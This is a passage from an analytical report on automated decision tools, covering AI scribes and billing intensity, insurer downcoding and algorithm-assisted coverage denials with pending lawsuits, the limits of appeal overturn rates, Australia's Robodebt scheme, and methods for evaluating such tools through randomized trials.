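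The increases are large, but the study can't show that scribes caused them. It has no comparison group, and most of the six years passed before scribes became common. The rules for choosing a level also changed in 2021, midway through the period. In Trilliant Health's earlier research, the share of established-patient visits billed at level 4 in US physician offices rose from 38.5 to 45.0 percent between 2018 and 2023. That 6.5-point rise is close to the smaller increases at the six systems, although it leaves out level 5 and covers one year less.

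Trilliant Health concludes that fraud is unlikely, because it would require coordination between software companies or doctors at unrelated health systems. But honest overbilling would still raise coding intensity everywhere if a product suggested slightly generous codes and thousands of busy doctors accepted them. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement*, Trilliant's chief research officer, Allison Oakes, says that the tools follow billing rules better than people do and are "potentially pushing the envelope a little bit", depending on how companies tune them.

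### The insurers' $2.3 billion

The best-known cost estimate comes from Blue Health Intelligence, the data partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, whose member insurers pay the bills. HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) reports that the estimate attributes $2.3 billion in extra spending over three years to hospitals' AI-enabled coding. The association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* is more cautious, saying that AI coding tools may account for about $663 million of spending on hospital admissions and that more aggressive coding may account for $1.67 billion or more of outpatient spending.

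The estimate concerns hospital billing in general, not just billing that involves AI scribes. Insurers usually pay a hospital a fixed sum for each admission, and more if the patient has complications or other serious conditions. Coding software can search the whole record, including lab results, for conditions that would move the admission into a higher-paying category.

Wennberg and colleagues calculated what inpatient admissions from 2024–2025 would have cost if the share coded as complex had stayed at its 2022–2023 level, and counted the difference as the cost of coding intensity. This difference includes any increase caused by sicker patients, and the calculation doesn't measure whether a hospital used AI. The link to AI rests on timing and public announcements by hospitals and software companies. Their brief analyzes only inpatient claims, while about 70 percent of the $2.3 billion is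 outpatient spending.

The findings on childbirth are stronger. Wennberg and colleagues compared how often hospitals recorded anemia from blood loss in maternity admissions with how often they gave transfusions:

| Hospitals | Anemia, spring 2022 | Anemia, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia codes grew by over 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
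| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

In the first group, diagnoses tripled while transfusions rose by half, which the brief calls "relatively flat". These hospitals had started well below the others, so at first they may have been recording cases they used to miss. But they ended well above the others, which is harder to explain as catching up. Transfusions are also an imperfect check, since doctors can treat milder anemia with iron.

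One insurer audited charts at a hospital system where diagnoses of this anemia had grown unusually fast. The system recorded it in 2.9 percent of maternity admissions in 2022 and 23.5 percent in 2024, but fewer than 20 percent of the coded cases met clinical criteria. If the audited cases were typical of 2024, coded cases that met the criteria made up less than 4.7 percent of admissions (0.20 × 23.5). The system may have been missing a few cases before, but most of the added diagnoses did not meet the insurer's criteria. However, the insurer had chosen an extreme case, and the audit did not establish that AI had added the codes.

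The association published a newer estimate in September 2026 of $942 million in extra costs for its member insurers. About 70 percent of that sum came from secondary diagnoses, some of which software can pick out from a single lab value, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that software vendors responded that their tools correct years of incomplete records.

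### Accurate codes can still cost more

Hospitals reject the insurers' account. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (August 2026) argues that patients are older and sicker, that simpler cases have moved out of hospitals, and that coding rules have changed. It adds that clinicians have legal and contractual duties to code correctly, whatever software they use. It accuses insurers of inconsistency because they describe their members as sicker when that raises their own payments.

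Insurers' objections to fuller notes are partly about who gets paid. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers more for members with more recorded diagnoses, so a fuller note can raise an insurer's income. The same note can also raise its costs when the insurer pays a doctor for each visit.

The hospitals' argument that patients are sicker is weaker. It relies on a 5 percent rise in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024, but hospitals calculate that index from the diagnoses they bill, so more aggressive coding would also raise it. Aging can't explain why anemia suddenly tripled among women giving birth at some hospitals but not others. The 2021 rule change better explains some of the shift in office visits.

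The two sides are also partly arguing about different questions. In the example of the sore knee, the level 4 code was accurate and the care was unchanged. According to Becker's summary of a University of Minnesota analysis, scribes may end up "simply justifying a more lucrative service code for an otherwise identical office visit". Whether insurers should pay more for such a visit depends on what the price was meant to cover. If prices were set when doctors routinely left things out of their notes, paying those prices for newly documented details raises spending even if every code is correct.

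To find out how many codes are correct, auditors could listen to a sample of recordings and assign codes without knowing what the clinic billed. If the auditors agreed with the higher codes, the older notes had been incomplete, but if they often chose lower ones, the clinic was overbilling. Trilliant Health says the evidence for such audits already exists because scribes create a digital record of each visit. But GAO found that some tools don't keep recordings or transcripts, and that few independent studies have tested the tools' accuracy.

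Audits would not show whether patients benefit, but a health system could test this by assigning AI scribes to clinicians at random and tracking prescriptions, tests and patients' health as well as bills. A newly recorded diagnosis may be worth paying for if it leads to treatment. Lab values could help show whether patients had really become sicker, because they don't depend on how a note is worded. GAO describes the overall effect on health spending as uncertain.

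### Insurers lower the codes

Insurers have acted without that evidence. On October 1, 2025, Cigna began lowering some level 4 and 5 visits by one level, a practice known as downcoding. The policy applies to physicians who, in Cigna's view, often bill these levels for visits whose main diagnosis and other claim details don't suggest that much complexity (Cantrell, 2025, *Cigna's downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups*). Cigna's examples of such diagnoses include "earache" and "sore throat".

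The American Academy of Family Physicians objects that the diagnosis on a claim can't determine the visit's billing level, because coding rules base that level on time or medical decision-making, as documented in the record. A patient may come in with a sore throat and spend most of the visit discussing heart medication. If the claim lists the sore throat first, the visit can look simpler than it was.

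The policy is narrower than some of its critics suggest. Cigna said more than 97 percent of clinicians who bill these levels would be unaffected at first. *Cigna Clarifies Terms, Conditions of Its High-Level E/M Downcoding Policy* (Pierce, 2025) reports that the policy singles out physicians who consistently code higher than their peers over 12 months. After five appeals, a physician can ask to leave the program, and Cigna will agree if at least 80 percent of the reviewed claims were billed correctly. When the policy began, physicians had to fax the supporting records.

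This does not show that AI scribes caused Cigna's policy. Cigna says the policy protects customers from improper bills, and coding intensity was rising before scribes became common. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, nevertheless treat downcoding as part of a "coding arms race", in which clinics use scribes to support higher codes and insurers respond with audits, automatic reductions or lower rates. According to AJMC (2026), actuaries at 27 health plans ranked providers' use of AI to increase revenue as the leading driver of higher costs for 2027.

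Hardy (2026) reports in *Are payors downcoding your evaluation and management services?* that more insurers were adopting automatic downcoding by September 2026. States have begun to resist. Cigna delayed its policy for some plans in California because of questions from state regulators. In March 2026 Indiana passed a law that requires insurers to notify physicians of downcoding and restricts reductions based on diagnosis, according to the American Medical Association's *March 27, 2026* (2026).

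### Why a clinic without a scribe can lose

A rule like Cigna's might at first affect clinics with AI scribes, because their codes rise above those of their peers. But once most clinics have scribes, higher codes become normal. A clinic without one may then have less detailed notes to support an appeal, and it could lose money if insurers respond by cutting rates for everyone.

In an invented example, two clinics each see 1,000 patients, and an insurer pays $90 for a level 3 visit and $120 for a level 4 visit. Both clinics do enough work to justify level 4 in 500 visits, but their incomplete notes support it in only 400. One clinic then gets a scribe and bills all 500. To bring its total spending back down, the insurer cuts both rates by about 1.4 percent:

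| | Before the scribe | After the scribe | After the rate cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with a scribe | $102,000 | $105,000 | $103,478 |
| Clinic without one | $102,000 | $102,000 | $100,522 |
| Insurer's total | $204,000 | $207,000 | $204,000 |

The second clinic, which never used the software, loses about $1,500 even though its patients and notes haven't changed. The first clinic coded every visit correctly, so checking its scribe's notes against the recordings would reveal no problem, and the loss appears only in the second clinic's accounts.

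Dai and colleagues warn that late adopters could miss the temporary gain and then work under the lower rates. No study has yet measured how often this happens. The clinics most at risk are small practices and poorly funded hospitals, which GAO notes may be unable to afford AI scribes or the technical support and training the tools require.

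## Automated insurance denials and the rate of appeal

When an insurer lowers a billing code, the patient has already seen the doctor. A denial of prior authorization comes earlier and can prevent the care. Prior authorization is a requirement that a doctor get the insurer's approval before a treatment if the insurer is to pay for it. Insurers use it to avoid paying for unnecessary care. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, 99 percent of members need it for some services, usually expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). (KFF is a health policy research organization.)

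### From a request to an appeal

The doctor's office sends the insurer a request with supporting records. Software may then check whether the patient meets the insurer's criteria, recommend a decision and draft the letter. The law requires many plans to have a medical professional review every denial. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) warns that a reviewer who starts from a software-written summary may already have an answer in mind. Insurers also use software to decide how much longer a patient's care should continue and whether to pay claims for care already given.

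KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a median response time of about one day for standard Medicare Advantage requests in 2025, although the rules allowed 14 days. After a denial, the patient or doctor can ask the insurer to reconsider. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Someone who doesn't appeal can pay for the care, accept a cheaper alternative or go without.

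### What is documented and what the lawsuits allege

In a 2024 survey of large insurers by state insurance regulators, 37 percent said they used AI for prior authorization and 44 percent for deciding claims. These figures don't show how often the software recommended a denial or whether its recommendations were right. Mello and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors when they have used AI.

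The best-known tool is nH Predict, which belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others to forecast how many days of care the patient will need in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after leaving the hospital. It is not a language model. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, cites internal documents, first reported by the news site STAT, in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the forecast. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a forecast of 20 days, 1 percent is about five hours. If managers applied the target to each patient, staff had almost no room to override the tool, whatever its accuracy.

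UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this kind of care rose from 8.7 percent in 2019 to 22.7 percent in 2022. These figures are from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report, as summarized in CEPR's *Senate Report Shows How Medicare Advantage Giants Lie to Seniors*. The company began using nH Predict in July 2019, so the timing is consistent with the tool increasing denials. But UnitedHealthcare also brought in naviHealth to handle the reviews, and a comparison over time can't separate the software's effect from that of the contractor's staff, targets and rules.

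Patients have sued UnitedHealth and Humana, which also used naviHealth, alleging that the insurers let nH Predict replace doctors' judgment. According to the two sides' *Rule 26(f) Joint Status Report and Proposed Discovery Plan* (2025), the patients suing Humana say reviewers had to follow the forecast exactly. Humana calls this "categorically false" and says physicians made every denial individually, using Medicare's criteria. It adds that at least one of the named patients never had a forecast. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum likewise says nH Predict supports care and does not decide claims. A third suit concerns PxDx, a system that allegedly let Cigna's doctors reject claims in batches, at about one a second.

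| Insurer | Main claims still going ahead | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | Breach of contract and of the duty of good faith | Exchanging evidence; in August 2026 the patients had not yet asked to sue as a class |
| Humana | The same, plus unjust enrichment and fraud | Request to sue as a class due October 15, 2026, with arguments running to April 2027 |
| Cigna | Breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition | In August 2026 both sides proposed an October 29 deadline for the request to sue as a class |

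The dates come from the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) in the UnitedHealth case, the *Order* (2026) of the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky in the Humana case, and the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in the Cigna case. All three insurers were still defending the suits in late September 2026, and no court had decided whether the central allegations were true.

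The rulings so far have been based on the insurers' own promises. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* explains that the surviving claims against UnitedHealth depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge in the Cigna case also relied on the company's requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). UnitedHealth could therefore win or lose regardless of how accurate nH Predict's forecasts were.

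In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on staff training, pay and performance reviews, some from as early as 2017. The judge wanted to see how staff incentives changed after the company began using the tool. The documents could help separate the effect of the forecasts from that of the targets, though the public may never see most of them.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

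The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that about 90 percent of appealed denials were overturned, which many people have repeated as a "90% error rate". It also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. If both figures are right, then out of 10,000 denials, patients appealed 20 and won 18. Those appeals don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

KFF has better figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole. In 2024, insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 percent of the total. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed denials. The figures cover all denials, whether or not AI played a part, because insurers don't have to report the two kinds separately.

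Out of 1,000 denials, then, about 115 led to an appeal. Insurers reversed about 93 of them and upheld 22. Nobody appealed the remaining 885. If *u* is the unknown share of those 885 that were wrong, and every appeal reached the right answer, then

share of denials that were wrong = 0.093 + 0.885 × *u*

The share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3 percent, if every unappealed denial was right, to 97.8 percent, if every unappealed denial was wrong. Nationwide, that is between about 380,000 and about 4 million wrongful denials. The share is 80.7 percent only if unappealed denials were wrong exactly as often as appealed ones, which there is no particular reason to expect.

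Even this range depends on appeals reaching the right answer. A reversal may mean only that the doctor's office left out a document the first time. An insurer that approves 10 of 14 therapy sessions has issued a partial denial, and adding two more on appeal could count as a partial reversal. The insurer may also have been right the first time and reversed its decision anyway, because losing before the independent reviewer lowers its Medicare quality rating.

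The rules for appeals can change the overturn rate even if the original decisions stay the same. In 2025, large insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in privately managed Medicaid plans and 43 percent in the federal insurance marketplace. Only Medicare Advantage automatically sends denials upheld on appeal to independent review. The government's health inspector general has suggested that this makes insurers review their denials more carefully, so a high overturn rate may partly show that the appeals process works.

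The 67 percent figure is the most recent for Medicare Advantage, but it can't replace the 2024 figure in the calculation because insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they received. The two years also aren't directly comparable. The 2025 data cover only standard requests at six large insurers, and KFF weighted them by enrollment. This gives more influence to UnitedHealth, which has many members but receives relatively few requests per member and denies a large share of them. The weighting may help explain why the denial rate is 12 percent in the 2025 data, compared with 7.7 percent for 2024.

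### Who appeals

People appeal more often when more money is at stake. The inspector general examined three kinds of care after a hospital stay, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarizes the results. The last column applies the calculation above to each kind:

| Facility | Average Medicare payment per stay | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share of denials that were wrong |
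|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 36% | 36% | 13–77% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | $24,000 | 31% | 43% | 13–82% |
| Skilled nursing | $16,000 | 18% | 95% | 17–99% |

(The payments are from traditional Medicare in 2023.)

The overturn rate for appealed denials of nursing care is almost three times the rate for long-term hospital care. But so few people appealed the nursing denials that the minimum shares of wrongful denials are close, at 17 and 13 percent. Among denials nobody appealed, the share that were wrongful may still differ greatly between the two types of care.

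The pattern probably has causes besides money. A patient waiting for a long-term care hospital is often already in another hospital, where staff know how to file an appeal and want to free the bed. A patient at home may have only the insurer's letter. Mello and colleagues say that few people appeal partly because these letters are hard to understand, and KFF notes that the process takes time. Patients may also be too ill to appeal. Gene Lokken, the first patient named in the UnitedHealth suit, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. The insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

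These reasons affect the unknown share *u* in different ways. If doctors appeal only the denials they expect to win, the remaining denials are more often correct than the overturn rate suggests. If the sickest patients have the strongest cases but the least energy to appeal, many of the remaining denials are wrong. Appeal rates also differ widely between insurers, from 1.6 percent of denials at Kaiser to 19.9 percent at CVS, so comparing insurers by overturn rate can be badly misleading.

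### Counting silence as agreement

An insurer that treats every unappealed denial as correct will overestimate how often its denials are correct. In a hypothetical example, 400 of 1,000 denials are wrong, and appeals correct 93 of them. The insurer would then record 907 denials as correct when only 600 were. A software developer who tests a model against those records would score it as accurate when it repeats the other 307 mistakes.

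Every denial in these records has an outcome, but some of the outcomes are wrong, so training a new model on them raises a different problem from selective labels. Mello and colleagues warn that AI trained this way can entrench past mistakes by treating old denials as correct. They also worry about models that predict which appeals will succeed, since these learn from the insurer's past behavior and could encourage it to keep denying the same requests.

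Reviewing a random sample of unappealed denials would make the range of 9 to 98 percent much narrower. Suppose independent doctors examined 200 of them and judged 20 percent to be wrong. The estimated share of all denials that were wrong would then be 0.093 + 0.885 × 0.20, or about 27 percent, with a margin of error of about 5 points, though the doctors could make mistakes too.

An insurer has a financial reason not to review denials that patients don't appeal. Out of 100 denials of skilled nursing care, patients appeal about 18 and win 17, which leaves 83 in place. At $16,000 a stay, the insurer avoids up to $1.3 million in payments, minus whatever it spends on other care for those patients. This calculation doesn't show that any insurer denies care to save money. But in a July letter to UnitedHealthcare, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) said it had obtained documents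 indicating that insurers "sought ways to deny increasing shares of this expensive care".

### When appealing gets cheaper

Hospitals and patients can use a language model to read a denial letter, find the relevant parts of the medical record and draft an appeal in minutes. If appeals of nursing care denials rose from 18 to 50 per 100 and 95 percent of them still succeeded, about 52 of every 100 denials would stand instead of 83. An insurer would save much less by denying doubtful requests and would have more appeals to answer. It might approve more requests at the start or buy software to answer the appeals.

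Medicare Advantage data showed no sign of such a surge in appeals by 2024. The number of appeals grew by about a quarter, from roughly 370,000 in 2023 to 470,000 in 2024, but denials grew just as fast. The share of denials that people appealed had risen from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.7 percent in 2023, and was 11.5 percent in 2024. Drafting tools have improved greatly since then, but the 2025 data don't include the number of appeals, so they can't show whether people are now appealing more.

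The overturn rate isn't a good substitute, because AI could raise or lower it even if the insurer's original decisions stayed the same. The share of appeals that succeed will fall if AI leads people with weak cases to appeal, and rise if hospitals use it to pick the denials they are most likely to overturn.

The success rates that companies advertise for their appeal-writing tools have the same problem. About 80 percent of Medicare Advantage appeals succeeded in 2024, so a company's winning 80 percent of its customers' appeals doesn't by itself show that its tool helps. The company may also turn away weak cases. To show that its letters help, it would have to assign similar denials at random to its software or to the usual process, and count the denials in each group that nobody appealed.

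Court records are a second source of evidence, because clerks note the date of each filing and whether the person has a lawyer. If language models are making it easier to contest decisions, filings without lawyers should have grown faster than filings by lawyers since 2023. The comparison would have to cover the same types of case, since a rise in evictions could also bring more people to court without lawyers.

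### How Australia's Robodebt scheme survived its defeats

Even when people appeal and win, an institution can avoid learning from it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple automation without machine learning. The Department of Human Services used it to look for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights unless the person supplied better information.

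But the benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 by working for half the year, then claimed benefits for the other half and truthfully reported no income. The average is A$500 a fortnight, so it looks as if she hid A$500 in every fortnight she was on benefits. She receives a demand for money she doesn't owe. If she has moved house and never sees the department's letter asking about her income, the department uses the average anyway.

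Some people took their cases to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that an average was not enough to prove a debt, and he ruled the same way in later cases. The 2023 *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme describes how the department neither appealed such rulings nor applied their reasoning to everyone else. An appeal would have gone to a higher level of the tribunal, which publishes its decisions. The first-level rulings remained private, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't cite them.

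The department stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

The tribunal's rulings gave the department more information than most medical appeals give an insurer. If an insurer wrongly denies one patient a week of nursing care, the next patient's denial may still be right. Robodebt's flaw was in the calculation itself, so a ruling for one person cast doubt on every debt based only on an average, including those of people who had never appealed. The Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal publish first-level social security rulings that reach significant legal conclusions.

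## How to measure the effect on the whole institution

Kentucky, Virginia and Allegheny County each introduced their tools everywhere at once, and researchers later spent years trying to separate the tools' effects from other changes. An agency can avoid much of this work by planning the measurement before the launch.

### Cases, workers, teams or offices

The simplest trial randomly assigns cases to be decided with or without the tool. Each worker decides both kinds of cases, so differences between strict and lenient workers don't distort the result. People who come back with a new case should stay in the group they started in. In Utah, Imai and colleagues kept each defendant in the same group for every later arrest.

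When a trial randomizes cases, workers can carry lessons from the tool into cases where it is hidden, which makes its effect look smaller. They may also respond differently when they see the tool in only half of their cases, and Raji and Liu show that this can push the estimate in either direction. Suppose a tool recommends release for 25 of every 100 defendants whom a judge would otherwise jail. If she follows 40 percent of these recommendations when she sees the tool half the time, and 60 percent when she always sees it, the trial would show 10 extra releases per 100, but full adoption would produce 15. If frequent recommendations tire her, so that she follows 60 percent when she sees the tool half the time and 40 percent when she always sees it, the trial would show 15 and full adoption would produce 10.

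Randomizing workers solves this problem, because some always have the tool and others never do. But workers talk to each other, and one supervisor may review both groups, so the tool can still affect the workers who don't have it. Randomizing whole teams or offices deals with both problems, though an agency may have only six offices, which is too few to rule out chance as the cause of any difference.

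A useful compromise is to give some workers the tool for none of their cases, some for half and some for all. If workers who have the tool for half their cases decide the other half differently from workers who never have it, its influence has spread to those cases. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, suggests also assigning advisers to students at random within the group that has the tool, which would help separate the effect of the adviser's judgment from that of the software.

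### How long to run the trial

Effects can fade, as they did in Kentucky and Virginia, so a short trial may overstate them. A longer trial can still give a misleading average if workers change how they use the tool during the trial. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of such tools and found that only 51 dealt with this problem.

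They propose giving workers different schedules. Some always have the tool, some never do, some start at different times and some stop at different times. Here are invented results for the sixth month of such a trial:

| Worker's history with the tool | Correct decisions in month 6 |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| Got it for the first time in month 6 | 76% |
| Had it from the start | 73% |
| Had it from the start, lost it in month 6 | 67% |

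New users gain 6 points, but half of that gain disappears with experience. Workers who lose the tool do 3 points worse than those who never had it, which suggests that relying on it has weakened their judgment. A trial that compared only workers who always had the tool with workers who never had it would have shown a gain of 3 points, but not the decline with experience or the harm from losing the tool.

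The staggered starts also help explain why the benefit fades. If people who first get the tool in month 12 benefit as much as the month 1 starters did at first, the fading comes from long exposure. If they benefit less, something else has changed, such as the mix of cases. Neither result shows whether experienced workers are following the tool too readily or ignoring it, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing them.

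The design needs many workers. With monthly changes over a year, there are 24 different schedules, so assigning even one person to each requires 24 people. Wang and Baiocchi suggest that a trial with few workers might do better to compare "always" with "never". Their method also assumes that the tool stays the same throughout the trial, but suppliers often update their language models.

### Which outcomes to count

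A tool can change an institution's records without changing what happens to the people it serves, so at least one main outcome should come from outside those records. The Colorado child-protection trial used hospital visits, and studies of AI scribes could use lab results.

In criminal justice, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust missed court dates more than rearrests as a measure, because rearrests depend partly on how many police are looking. A court should count days in jail alongside missed dates, because people in jail can't miss court, and jailing more of them could make the court appear to succeed.

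The agency should choose its main outcomes before seeing any results. If it tests 20 unrelated outcomes and the tool has no effect, on average one will look statistically significant by chance.

### Enough workers as well as enough cases

When a trial randomizes workers, cases handled by the same worker are partly repeats of the same information. A standard formula shows how much this matters:

effective number of cases = total cases ÷ (1 + (cases per worker − 1) × *r*)

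Here *r* is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between workers. Even if *r* is only 2 percent, the loss is large:

| Workers | Cases per worker | Total cases | Effective number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 911 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 953 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 3,356 |

Doubling the caseload of the 20 workers adds almost nothing, while spreading the original 10,000 cases over 100 workers more than triples the useful information. Randomizing cases avoids most of this loss of information, but a study still needs several decision-makers, which the early Dane County data lacked.

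### The judge, the tool and both together

The Dane County trial randomly assigned whether the judge saw the tool's recommendation, so it tested only judges deciding with and without the tool. The method that Ben-Michael and colleagues used there can also compare these with the tool deciding alone. It uses the judge's decision, the defendant's later behavior and the tool's recommendation in every case, including those where the judge didn't see the recommendation.

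The method counts two kinds of error, which are giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime and requiring cash bail when it was unnecessary. Researchers can observe only the first because of selective labels, meaning that they don't see how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

Randomization makes it possible to measure the *change* in this hidden error. In an invented example, each group has 100 defendants:

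| | Judge alone | Judge with tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 15 | 17 | +2 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 60 | 63 | +3 |
| Cash bail | 25 | 20 | −5 |

Because the groups were assigned at random, roughly the same number of people in each, *N*, would behave well on a signature bond. The judge alone gave signature bonds to 60 of these people, so *N* − 60 got unnecessary cash bail. With the tool, the judge gave signature bonds to 63, so *N* − 63 got unnecessary cash bail, which is 3 fewer whatever *N* is. The group with the tool also had 2 more crimes after a signature bond, so total errors fell by 1.

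The two errors may not be equally bad. If an unnecessary cash bail counts *w* times as much as a signature bond followed by a crime, then

change in weighted errors = 2 − 3*w*

The tool helps if *w* is above two-thirds and does harm if it is below.

The tool never decided cases alone, so its error rate has to be bounded rather than measured directly. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that in 659 of the 943 Dane County cases where the judge did not see the tool's printout, the judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation. Both make the same errors in those cases, so those cases drop out of the comparison. In another 195, the judge chose a signature bond and the tool recommended cash bail, so researchers know how the person behaved under the signature bond. Only in the remaining 89, where the judge required cash bail and the tool recommended a signature bond, do researchers not know how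 the person would have behaved under a signature bond.

About a quarter of the people in the data committed a new crime. If the same was true of the 195, the tool would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on about 146 of them. At most, it would have spared all 89 others an unnecessary bail. So the tool alone would have imposed between 57 and 146 more unnecessary bails than the judge did. This calculation is rough, but it shows how a comparison can clearly favor one side even when some outcomes are missing. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the actual outcomes and combine both groups to narrow the range.

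Researchers can test other models on the same data, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did with Llama 3, because they need only the model's answer for each case. This test shows how a new model would decide alone, but not how a judge would respond to its answers.

Researchers can also use the data to help decide when to show a recommendation. For new crime, the best simple rule found was to show judges the recommendation only when the defendant had fairly high scores and a flag for violence. This rule would have cut the error rate by only about 1 percentage point.

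The method rests on several assumptions:

- Chance, or something equivalent to it, determines who sees the recommendation, and every case could have landed in either group.
- The tool affects the outcome only through the decision being studied. This would fail if a judge told a defendant about the score and the defendant behaved differently as a result.
- Showing the tool in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in another.

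The second assumption may not hold in Dane County. Danser and colleagues say that the prosecution and defense also had the printout. Judges could also order monitoring or drug testing, which the analysis leaves out. If the printout led to more monitoring of people on signature bonds, it could have changed their behavior without changing the type of bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make the third assumption more plausible, but a judge could still learn from one defendant's printout and apply the lesson to the next defendant.

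### When a trial is impossible

Observational evidence is often weak. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 22 observational studies of risk tools. The review found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Some study designs are better than others, but each misses some effects.

An agency can introduce the tool in one office at a time, as SCREEN did with hospital wards, and compare the offices that have it with those still waiting. SCREEN randomized the order. If enthusiastic offices go first instead, their enthusiasm may explain the results. The comparison also ends once every office has the tool, so it provides little evidence about lasting effects. Earlier adopters are not a reliable substitute for the waiting offices, because the tool's effect on them may still be changing. If their benefit fades by 5 points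 as a new office adopts the tool and gets no benefit, the new office will seem to have gained 5 points.

Researchers can compare people just above and just below a cut-off, as they did in Kentucky and Virginia. This can isolate the effect of a recommendation, but only for people near the cut-off. The result can also be misleading about the whole system. For example, Virginia's tool changed sentences at the cut-off but did not reduce imprisonment overall.

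Technical faults can create a comparison by accident. Allegheny County's wrong scores showed how screeners behave when the tool is mistaken, but not what they would have done without it. A fault is useful only if it affects cases more or less at random, or if researchers can adjust for what triggered it.

Finally, an agency can run the model on live cases without showing anyone the results. It can then measure the model's accuracy before the model affects the records, see how often staff already agree with it, and estimate how many alerts or referrals it would produce. The test can also reveal faults in the live data. Allegheny could have found its fault by comparing the live scores with scores calculated from stored records. But because no one sees the results, the agency can't learn how people would use them.

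### Whether anyone has time to act

A good prediction is of little use if nobody is free to respond to it. Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel (2021), in *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, used records of 19,331 surgical admissions in Los Angeles to simulate a clinician who sees up to eight patients a day. The clinician picks the patients whom a model rates most likely to return through the emergency department. The table shows how many of the patients who did return would have been among those the clinician saw:

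| Model | AUC | Clinician works Mondays | Clinician works Monday to Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOSPITAL score | 0.72 | 86 | 437 |
| LACE score | 0.74 | 91 | 456 |
| Regression without lab tests | 0.73 | 155 | 502 |
| Regression with lab tests | 0.85 | 258 | 672 |

When a clinician works only on Mondays, the regression without lab tests catches 70 percent more patients than LACE, although its AUC is slightly lower. LACE gives a score only on the day a patient goes home, so the clinician misses everyone who leaves on any other day. The regression gives a score as soon as surgery ends. With a clinician there five days a week, its advantage shrinks to 10 percent. The weakest model with five days of staff time catches more patients than the best model with one day, though the staff cost about six times as much.

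More referrals can also slow down the service for everyone. A stylized model of a queue shows how quickly this can happen. One investigator handles cases in order of arrival, and both the gaps between arrivals and the time each case takes vary randomly in a standard way. Utilization, *u*, is the share of the investigator's time that the cases take up. The average wait before work on a case begins is

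average wait = *u* ÷ (1 − *u*), measured in average case lengths

At a utilization of 0.90, the wait is 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9 case lengths. If a new tool raises referrals by 10 percent, utilization rises to 0.99 and the wait to 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99 case lengths. If a case takes a day, families' wait grows from 9 working days to 99. If the investigator had started out busy only half the time, the same increase in referrals would lengthen the wait from 1 day to about 1.2.

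The calculation leaves out how real agencies adapt. They put urgent cases first, hire staff, rush investigations or accept fewer reports. Staff in Allegheny County and the Colorado trial, for instance, kept accepting about the same share of reports. The queue would also take a long time to reach 99 days. Still, the arithmetic shows why an agency already near its limit should measure waiting times before it adds referrals.

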